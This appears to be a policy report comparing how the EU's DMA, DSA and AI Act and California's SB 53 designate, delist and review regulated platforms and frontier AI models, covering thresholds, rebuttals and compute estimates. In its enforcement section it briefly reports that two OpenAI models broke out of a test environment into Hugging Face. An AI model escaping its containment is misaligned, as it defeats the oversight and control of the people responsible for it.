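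An assistant with 100 million users but only 2,000 developers building for it would miss the threshold of 10,000 business users, so the Commission would need to use the qualitative route to designate its provider.

Some chatbots might instead count as search engines, as ChatGPT does under the DSA. The DMA's definition of search results covers information in any format, including a direct answer. But counting business users would be awkward, because the annex counts businesses whose websites are in the search engine's index, and ChatGPT relies on outside search providers.

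A company that only sells other businesses access to its own AI model is harder to fit into one of the law's categories. It doesn't run a marketplace for other developers' models, as Amazon does with Bedrock, and its customers may never use the model as an assistant. If no category fits, the Commission can't designate the company, however strong its position is.

The Commission can't add a category by itself. It has to investigate, report within 18 months and propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council must then pass. If a qualitative designation followed, it would take about another year, plus six months for compliance. The total is about three years, not counting the time to pass the amendment.

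### Too slow, or sensibly cautious?

The case of cloud computing supports critics who think this process is too slow. The DMA has included cloud computing as a category since it was adopted in 2022. The law began to apply in May 2023, but AWS and Azure would not have to comply until June 2027 at the earliest, more than four years later. The Open Markets Institute urged the Commission to confirm its preliminary findings as quickly as possible. An AI service could gain or lose most of its users in four years.

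The qualitative route doesn't always save much time. Under the ordinary procedure, a virtual assistant that passes both user thresholds every year from 2025 would probably have to comply by about November 2028. If the Commission instead opened a qualitative investigation in January 2027 and finished on time a year later, the company would have to comply by July 2028, only about four months sooner. The Commission could save much more time by starting earlier, but the evidence that the service will last would then be weakest.

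The Commission holds that the existing categories are enough for now. That is reasonable for assistants, which already have a category. Broad definitions can also cover products that lawmakers didn't have in mind, as the DSA's definition of a search engine did with ChatGPT. A category drafted around the chatbots of 2023 might have missed assistants that shop and book on a user's behalf. The case for waiting is weaker for companies that sell access to models, since no existing category clearly covers them and adding one takes years. Starting an investigation into a new category now could shorten a later delay without committing the Commission to proposing one.

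The DSA has no comparable route for services below 45 million users. The Commission can reject a provider's user figure and determine the number itself, as it did with Pornhub, but that number still has to reach the threshold. The Commission can't list a smaller platform under the DSA even if it has strong evidence that the platform is harmful. The AI Act is closer to the DMA in this respect, because it lets the Commission designate a model below the Act's compute threshold.

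## How does a name come off, and who checks that the list is still right?

A service that falls below a threshold stays on the list until the Commission decides to remove it. So far the Commission has done this once under each law. It removed Facebook Marketplace from the DMA list in April 2025 and the video-chat site Stripchat from the DSA list a month later.

### Two ways out

Under Article 33 of the DSA, the Commission must end a designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, regardless of why the audience shrank or whether the service has become safer. The extra duties then last another four months.

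The DMA is less mechanical. Article 4, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*, lets the Commission amend or repeal a designation at any time if the facts behind it have changed substantially or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can act at a company's request or on its own initiative, so it can correct a mistake without waiting for a court. Article 4 sets no deadline for answering a request.

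The DSA makes it easier to get on the list than to get off. A single six-month average of 45 million users is enough for listing, but removal takes a full year below that number. A platform that reports 46, 44, 46 and 44 million users in four successive half-years therefore stays on the list throughout. If one low figure were enough for removal, the platform could gain and lose its duties twice in two years, and might never finish an audit.

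The DMA's presumption for listing a service requires three years above the user thresholds, but in practice Facebook Marketplace came off the list after only one year below the threshold for business users.

Disputes about how to count users can also keep a service designated. The European Commission now lists 74.5 million users for Zalando's retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. The lower figure has been under the 45 million threshold since Zalando first published one, but the Commission counts visitors to the whole site, so the year below the threshold required for removal has never begun.

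### Stripchat

The Commission designated Stripchat on 20 December 2023 and removed it on 27 May 2025. EUbusiness reports that Stripchat had asked to be removed, and that the Commission first assessed whether its user numbers had been below the threshold for a year.

This exit is slow. Stripchat had the extra duties of a very large platform for about 17 months, from around 20 April 2024 until late September 2025, and was too small to qualify for at least 12 of them. It had completed a year below the threshold of 45 million users by 27 May 2025, so it must have fallen below that number by 27 May 2024, about five weeks after the duties began.

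Stripchat still has to follow the DSA's general rules, including the duty to protect minors. The Cyprus Radio Television Authority now supervises it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

Stripchat also remained under investigation after its removal. On the day the Commission announced the removal, it opened proceedings against Stripchat and three other pornography sites. It issued preliminary findings against Stripchat in March 2026, six months after the extra duties ended. A platform therefore can't escape an ongoing investigation simply by shrinking.

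The Commission also set a supervisory fee for Stripchat in November 2025. Its operator, Technius, sued to annul the fee decision in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*).

These unresolved issues may explain why Technius kept fighting a designation that no longer applied. At a hearing in November 2025, it asked the judges to annul the 2023 decision, arguing that new data showed Stripchat should never have been on the list (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). If Technius were right, the Commission would find it much harder to defend the fee, or any finding that Stripchat had broken rules that apply only to listed services.

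Outsiders can't judge this argument, because by November 2026 the Commission had published neither its original decision nor an exact user figure for Stripchat.

The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 intervened in the case on the Commission's side. ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice* argues that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation, and that Stripchat's risks to society warrant its classification. The first argument is a good reason to check a provider's figures carefully. The second is weaker, because the DSA lists services by size, not by how dangerous they are.

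### Facebook Marketplace

Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods, came off the DMA list because Meta removed businesses from it.

| Date | Event | Days since Meta's first change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Meta limits the number of listings per user | 0 |
| 5 September 2023 | The Commission designates Marketplace | 36 |
| 5 March 2024 | Meta asks the Commission to remove it | 218 |
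| 31 December 2024 | End of the year for which the Commission counts business users | 519 |
| 23 April 2025 | The Commission removes Marketplace | 632 |
| 3 June 2026 | The General Court annuls the original designation | 1,038 |

In its request, Meta said it had taken measures to make Marketplace a service for consumers only. According to the European Commission, these included removing the users whom the 2023 decision had identified as businesses. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and took it off the list. Meta had also argued that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway, but the Commission didn't need to examine that point.

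The Commission took 414 days to grant the request, whereas it has 45 working days to decide whether to add a service. Most of the delay is probably because the DMA counts business users over a whole year, and 301 of the 414 days had passed by the end of 2024.

Meta made its request exactly six months after the designation, just as its duties were due to begin, so Marketplace had gatekeeper duties for almost the whole time Meta was waiting for an answer.

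The General Court later found that the Commission should have dealt with Meta's changes in its original decision. The Commission had relied only on data for the three years before the designation and had not taken account of the limit on listings, which Meta introduced five weeks before the decision. According to the court's press release, a decision must be lawful on the facts at the time it is adopted. The court also found that the Commission had not properly explained how businesses could still offer goods to consumers through Marketplace after the change, and called its reasons "hypothetical and incomplete".

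A Meta spokesperson said the ruling on Marketplace "confirms that it should not have been designated in the first place", according to Channels TV's *EU Court Hands Meta Partial Win Over Tech Rules* (2026). That goes further than the judgment, which held that the Commission had used the wrong approach and given inadequate reasons, but didn't decide that a proper assessment would have cleared Marketplace.

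The Meta ruling matters for future designations, although Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) called it "largely procedural" because Marketplace was already off the list. A company that changes its service shortly before a decision can now insist that the Commission examine the change, even though the user thresholds cover the previous three years.

### Did Meta evade the law?

Meta's two changes to Marketplace need separate answers. According to the court's press release, the limit on listings made the Commission's criterion for identifying business users unusable. Suppose a regulator treats anyone with more than 50 listings as a business, and a marketplace then limits everyone to 40. The regulator's count of businesses falls to zero, but a shop that used to advertise 60 items can stay and advertise 40. Such a limit can hide businesses from the regulator without making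 them less dependent on the marketplace.

A site used only by private individuals isn't a gateway for businesses. On this view, Meta gave up the position that the DMA regulates when it removed businesses from Marketplace, so it didn't evade the law. It also didn't split Marketplace into smaller services, which the DMA prohibits.

However, Meta came off the list by turning away businesses that sold on its platform, so they lost a place to sell. The DMA is supposed to help businesses like these, which depend on large platforms.

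Meta's exit therefore seems legitimate but not much of a success for the DMA. The case for calling it evasion would be stronger if Meta let the businesses return. If it readmitted them in January 2027 and had more than 10,000 that year and in each of the next two, Marketplace would meet the three-year test only at the end of 2029. Notification, a decision and compliance usually take about ten months, so its duties would return in about November 2030.

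The Commission could act sooner through qualitative designation, but a simpler remedy would be a rule that a service returning within a few years qualifies on its latest annual figures. The DMA has no such rule.

### The reviews

Besides handling requests, the Commission must review each gatekeeper's status and the list of its core platform services at least every three years. The gatekeeper's duties continue during the review. The first reviews were due by 5 September 2026, three years after the first designations.

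In April 2026, a staff document circulated by the Council of the European Union said that the Commission would review Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft that year. It didn't mention ByteDance, although the Commission had designated ByteDance on the same day as the other five and the three-year rule applies to every gatekeeper.

The results of the European Commission's three-year reviews are hard to trace. On 18 November 2026, the news items on its *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* page included court rulings, fines and new compliance measures, but no outcome of a three-year review. Article 4 requires a new decision only if the Commission finds that the facts have changed, so it may have finished a review on time without issuing one. Outsiders can't tell such a review from a late one. A short public notice confirming each gatekeeper's status would solve this.

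Article 4 also requires the Commission to check at least once a year whether more companies meet the conditions. This check is probably more important for keeping the list accurate, because a company that is wrongly missing from the list has little reason to come forward. A company that no longer belongs on it has a strong reason to ask for removal, and both removals so far began with such a request.

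Virtual assistants show why the yearly check matters. In the DMA consultation, some respondents wanted the Commission to designate assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. According to the staff document, no company has notified the Commission of an assistant that meets the thresholds. Perhaps no assistant does, but the Commission can't be sure without checking the numbers itself.

Competitors can also challenge the Commission's decisions. Opera challenged the decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser, but the General Court fully upheld it, the European Commission reports.

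### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Even a careful review will produce the wrong list if the thresholds are out of date. The DSA's threshold is adjusted as the EU's population changes, while the DMA's thresholds of €7.5 billion in turnover and €75 billion in market value stay fixed unless lawmakers change them.

A fixed sum of money slowly becomes easier to reach as prices rise. The table shows what €7.5 billion would be worth in today's money after several years of inflation. It also shows what share of the EU's population 45 million users would be if that population grew from 450 million by 0.2% a year. The growth and inflation rates are illustrative.

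| Years from now | €7.5 billion at 2% inflation | €7.5 billion at 4% inflation | 45 million users as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €6.8 billion | €6.2 billion | 9.9% |
| 10 | €6.2 billion | €5.1 billion | 9.8% |
| 20 | €5.0 billion | €3.4 billion | 9.6% |

At 2% inflation, the turnover threshold loses a third of its real value in 20 years. A company with €6.5 billion in EU turnover that grew only as fast as prices would pass it in the eighth year. The market value threshold could become easier to meet even faster, because share prices tend to rise more than consumer prices over long periods. If share prices rose by 7% a year, a company worth €40 billion would pass €75 billion in about ten years by keeping up with the market.

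The meaning of the user threshold barely changes in comparison. In this example the population grows by only about 4% in 20 years, less than the 5% at which the Commission must adjust the DSA's figure. The DMA's fixed threshold of 45 million users would have kept its meaning just as well. What the law measures matters more here than whether it has a procedure for updating the number. Training compute, the AI Act's main measure, is more like the sum of money than the number of users.

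Inflation gradually makes the DMA's financial test easier to meet, but it can't put a company on the list by itself, since the company also needs a service with enough users.

The Commission must also review the DMA itself every three years, separately from its reviews of the gatekeepers. In the first such review, completed in April 2026, it concluded that the thresholds were set correctly. Some respondents had asked for a period shorter than three years because AI services change quickly, while some gatekeepers and their trade associations called the thresholds arbitrary.

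The Commission's record suggests that the thresholds work well as a first filter but not as a final test. According to the staff document, companies have submitted 15 rebuttals. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into five. Wolters Kluwer's commentary noted that the companies investigated also kept their services off the list. Altogether, 12 services met the thresholds but were not important gateways in the Commission's view, compared with 23 on the list. Without rebuttals, the same thresholds would have put all 12 on the list.

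The next review of the DMA is due by May 2029 under the European Commission's timetable. If that review recommends different amounts, the European Parliament and the Council will still have to agree on them.

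## How does the EU AI Act identify and list the most capable models?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for model developers on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission must keep a public list of these models, as the platform laws require it to do for platforms. But the list matters less under the AI Act, because a provider's duties begin as soon as its model meets a legal test, whether or not the model is listed. A platform's extra duties begin some months after the Commission names it.

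### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Only general-purpose models can have systemic-risk status. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They allow exceptions both for models that meet the test and for models that don't. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the required compute. By the same reasoning, a weather model could exceed any compute threshold in the Act without having any systemic-risk duties.

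The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two routes to systemic-risk status. The first covers models with "high impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to test whether a model is general-purpose.

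The second route is a Commission decision that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission has to assess the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act as a whole. They include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

This resembles qualitative designation under the DMA, which also considers both groups of users and gives its criteria no fixed weights. The AI Act's approach lets the Commission designate a model that needed little compute but that thousands of companies have built into their products. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel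 had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. An unchanged model can therefore stop meeting the definition when competing models improve.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. Providers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute, including after release. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached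 it.

This first step is much quicker than its equivalents in the platform laws because the Commission can learn about an AI model before it exists.

A provider can include in its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Both phrases also appear in the DMA. In its guidelines, the Commission also adopts the DMA's test that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Court of Justice upholds the strict reading of that test in ByteDance's case, the Commission will probably rely on the ruling against AI developers.

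A developer's most promising argument is that its model isn't among the most advanced. The developer can support this with benchmark results (scores on standard tests), or with forecast results if the model is unfinished. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument should be easier to make at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 5 × 10^25.

The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. If safeguards exempted a developer from the rules, those rules would no longer require it to keep the safeguards, so there is good reason to reject the argument, though doing so may seem harsh on careful developers.

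The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Before rejecting them, it lets the provider comment on a draft, and after a rejection the duties are treated as having applied since the model met the condition. A slow decision therefore hurts the provider, whereas under the DMA it postpones the duties. The guidelines set out a fairly clear procedure but don't commit the Commission to the speed that the chairs of the code of practice had asked for.

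If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate it anyway and fine the provider. The table compares the main steps with those of the DMA.

| Step | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the list names | Companies and their services | Models |
| Deadline to notify | Two months after meeting the thresholds | Two weeks after meeting the condition or learning that the model will |
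| Commission's deadline to answer a rebuttal | 45 working days, unless it opens an investigation | None |
| When the duties start | Six months after designation | When the model meets the condition, or when the provider learns of a designation under Annex XIII |
| Target for deciding on a candidate below the threshold | Twelve months | None |
| Who can change the main threshold | The European Parliament and the Council | The Commission, by delegated act |

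A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model designated under Annex XIII, but only after six months and only for new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. It doesn't mention models that acquired the status through the compute presumption, which are likely to be the large majority. Providers of these models may present arguments "with" the notification, when the model is new and most likely to be at the frontier. Two years later the model may be well behind the frontier, and the provider would have a better case but no explicit procedure for making it. The Commission could still choose to consider the case. Under the DMA, by contrast, any gatekeeper can ask for a new decision when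 the facts have changed substantially.

### Estimating the compute

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines describe two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips.

Suppose a developer plans a standard language model with 200 billion parameters and will train it on 8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. Training compute *C* is then roughly six times the number of parameters *P* times the number of tokens *D*:

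*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D* = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer can check this figure by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Using 10,000 chips for 22.5 days, each at half of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, also comes to about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the planned training run 4% below the threshold.

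Now suppose that some of the training text is synthetic, meaning that an AI model wrote it. The developer generates 2 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth for the training set and discards the rest. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, including the discarded text, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. If the model that writes the text also has 200 billion parameters, the extra compute is:

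2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to notify the Commission. If only the text the developer kept had counted, the total would have been 9.68 × 10^24, still below the threshold. On a literal reading, the developer could also get back below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, although that would not make the model less capable.

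Developers don't have to include other compute in the total, such as compute used for safety tests, which don't improve the model, or for failed experiments that taught only the engineers something. These exclusions are sensible because otherwise a company could cross the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly.

The 30% margin matters near the threshold, where an honest estimate could put a model that used between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on either side. The margin makes no difference for larger models. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's Llama 3 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

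Outsiders can make estimates like this when a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training data. Developers of many commercial models publish neither these details nor the training compute, and the AI Act doesn't require them to publish the compute figure they send to the Commission. A competitor that suspects the figure is too low therefore has much less information to check than one that doubts a platform's published user numbers.

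### Models built from other models

In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run, so an update doesn't need a new entry on the list. But a new main training run starts a new model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in the example, a third is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original has systemic-risk status, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifying company must notify it. The company can limit its technical documentation to what it changed.

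The Commission made this test relative because a given modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. This leads to odd results for the largest models. If a model was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without becoming its provider, although training a model from scratch with that much compute would trigger the presumption. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and that it may change its approach.

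A second gap lies just below the threshold. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 22%, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test. The first developer had no part in the modification, and it isn't clear which of them, if either, would have to notify the Commission. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still hold the second company responsible if it had changed the model significantly.

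Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a bigger problem for measuring models by compute. The developer of the smaller model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger one. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability while its counted compute stays far below the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission would then have to use the Annex XIII criteria to designate it.

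### Has the Commission published the list?

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version.

It is unclear whether the list exists, and if it does, the European Commission hasn't put it where providers are most likely to look. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the page where providers can look up their duties, links to the guidelines, the code of practice and a template for describing training data, and gives an email address for notifications. It doesn't link to a list, and neither does the official online edition of Article 52.

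Outsiders have also worked out for themselves which models qualify. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, argued that two OpenAI models, GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol, had systemic risk because of their size and their place at the frontier. Citing an official list would have been a simpler way to make the point.

The Commission may have reasons to be slow. Developers notify it before training is complete, so an entry could reveal a product the company hasn't announced. The Act also gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models may not have to be on the list yet.

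The duties apply with or without the list, but companies that modify other companies' models need it to check whether the original model has systemic-risk status. They often can't find out how much compute the original took, in which case the guidelines use one of the Act's general thresholds instead. A company then becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original has systemic-risk status, or more than a third of 10^23 FLOP when it doesn't. A company that doesn't know the original's status can't tell which of these limits applies, and they differ by a factor of 100.

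Successful rebuttals could be just as hard to trace. The Commission has to give the provider reasons for its decision, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish them. If a well-known model were missing from the list, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Commission had accepted a rebuttal or the provider had never notified the Commission.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could make decisions under Article 52 from 2 August 2025, but it gained its enforcement powers only a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

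The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety, security and independent testing. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but according to Mondaq, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

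Arab48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 links these companies to safety measures, while Mondaq links them to training summaries. Readers can't resolve the difference because neither set of recipients is public.

The training summaries are the best public evidence of who is complying, because every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish one. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and estimates that 20 models lacked one. Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab found some of the summaries almost by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation.

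These numbers suggest how hard it is to count models from outside. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, so at least that many models probably lacked a summary, 50% more than the Lab estimated. Some of the gap may come from models with a 2027 deadline, which the Lab left out. The numbers don't show how many models have systemic risk, because the duty to publish a summary also applies to general-purpose models below that level.

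The Lab also had trouble telling what counts as one model. Google published a single summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, and these often showed important differences. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Sol is a further development of Luna, one summary may be enough, but only OpenAI knows whether it is. The same difficulty would arise with every entry on a list of models, unlike the DSA list, which names services.

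The Act relies on developers to report incidents as well as compute. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened other sources of information, including a whistleblower tool. The tool may also be its best chance of finding a model that a developer has trained without notifying the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission still faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

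### More models above the threshold

The late 2024 edition of the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the new rules said that "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk. It also cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that reaching 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, observers expected "tens of models" to pass the threshold in the coming months. The chairs of the code of practice had already cited forecasts of hundreds of such models within a few years, although they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the duties.

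Falling training costs are enough to produce this growth. If, for illustration, training a model at the threshold costs €50 million today and the cost falls by a third each year, it will be about €15 million in three years and under €7 million in five. A well-funded start-up could afford that.

The AI Act handles this problem better than the DMA, at least on paper. Article 51 requires the Commission itself to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article uses "shall", and the current edition of the Commission's *General FAQ* uses "must".

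The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief the member states that September on an update. An internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. The official text of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's website describes it as "currently under review".

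### Raise the threshold, keep it or replace it

The code's chairs made the best argument for a higher threshold. The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold identifies that risk less well as those models improve.

Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Lowering costs is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't help identify which models are dangerous. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the code's safety chapter, have supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism.

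A higher threshold would also become outdated. If the compute that mid-sized developers can afford triples every year, that growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold, to 10^26 FLOP, in about two years. Since the review has already taken more than a year, the Commission would have to begin the next one soon after finishing this one.

The case for keeping the current threshold is stronger than its age suggests, because exceeding it only creates a presumption. A developer with an unremarkable model can contest that presumption, and the Commission at least learns that the model exists. Keeping the threshold also helps developers plan expensive training runs, because they know the rule in advance.

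Progress in training methods is another reason to be cautious about raising the compute threshold. If developers learn to get the same capability from half the compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP next year will be more capable than one trained with 10^25 FLOP today, even if it is further behind the frontier.

Keeping the threshold depends on rebuttals working well, which is its weakness. If 50 developers each submitted benchmark results and technical details, the AI Office would have to assess 50 cases with no deadline, and the developers would bear the full duties in the meantime. Under the DMA, the Commission has dealt with 15 rebuttals since 2023, and users and turnover are easier to compare than the abilities of AI models.

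The Commission could instead use capability tests, which would fit the legal definition best, and Article 51 already allows it to add benchmarks. But developers know the results only after training, so the Commission would lose its early warning. It would also have to decide which tests matter and replace them as models reached the maximum score. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority in its internal note, so such a change doesn't look imminent.

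Another candidate is reach, meaning how widely people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examined it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Reach shows how many people a faulty model could affect, but a model that helps a few experts build a weapon is dangerous even with hardly any users. Using reach would also bring the DSA's arguments about counting users into the AI Act, where they would be harder to settle because many people use a model only through another company's app.

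A relative compute threshold would keep the early warning and update automatically. The law could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. After a run of 2 × 10^27, it would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would fall below it. This follows the Act's definition closely. However, regulators would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which developers often keep secret, and one company could free its competitors from the presumption by training a much larger model.

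The Commission has also mentioned the possibility of adding further thresholds. Two levels could be useful if developers above 10^25 FLOP only had to notify, while those above a higher figure had all the duties. But Article 51 lets the Commission change thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, and the duties are in other articles. The European Parliament and the Council would therefore probably have to amend the Act to split the duties between two levels.

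## How do American state laws decide who is a large frontier developer?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI, and all three use the same two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has stricter duties. Companies classify themselves under these laws, so the duties apply without any official decision naming the company.

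### California's two tests

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two states copied its definitions. Its compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26. The law covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

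As under the AI Act, the rules can miss a model when one company builds on another's work. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. If two companies reach it only when their compute is combined, the model can be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer.

The revenue test counts gross revenue from every line of business in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls and anyone under the same control. A conglomerate therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that has no revenue.

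Investors are a harder case, because the law doesn't define control. The law firm Steptoe writes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. An investor with 60% of the voting shares almost certainly controls a company, but one with 20% and no say over the board probably doesn't, even if it supplies most of the money and chips.

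Using the previous year's revenue delays the stricter duties for a fast-growing company. If a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, even if its 2027 sales passed $500 million by the summer. If its revenue later falls to $490 million, it leaves the stricter tier the following January. Nobody has to approve the exit, and there is no equivalent of the DSA's requirement to stay below the threshold for a full year. A company can't leave the lower tier in the same way, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

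### Developers must recognise themselves

SB 53 does not create a list of developers or require a company to tell the state that it has crossed a threshold. Each company has to work out its own compute and revenue, and start complying if it meets the thresholds.

California will notice the large frontier developers that comply with SB 53, because they must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But a company that wrongly believes it is below the thresholds will send nothing. Outsiders may notice that it has no framework, but they would need to know its training compute to show that it should have one, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish that figure.

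Employees may be the best source of evidence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a violation to the state's Attorney General, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first two are meant to cover models and developers at the frontier, and the third is meant to cover well-resourced developers.

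The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change a definition. California's reviews are more frequent than the DMA's, but unlike the European Commission under the AI Act, the department can't change the compute threshold itself.

The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and adopt a federal definition where that would fit the law's purposes.

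No single measure does well on all of these criteria. Compute is hard for outsiders to check, and capability tests come too late, problems that also arise in the debate over the AI Act's threshold. Revenue is easy to verify for a publicly traded company but much harder to verify for a private one. The preference for early, simple tests is a reason to keep numerical thresholds, even though the department's main task is to make sure the definitions keep up with the technology. Requiring developers to disclose their compute would make the current test easier to verify, but the review covers only the definitions.

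### New York's register

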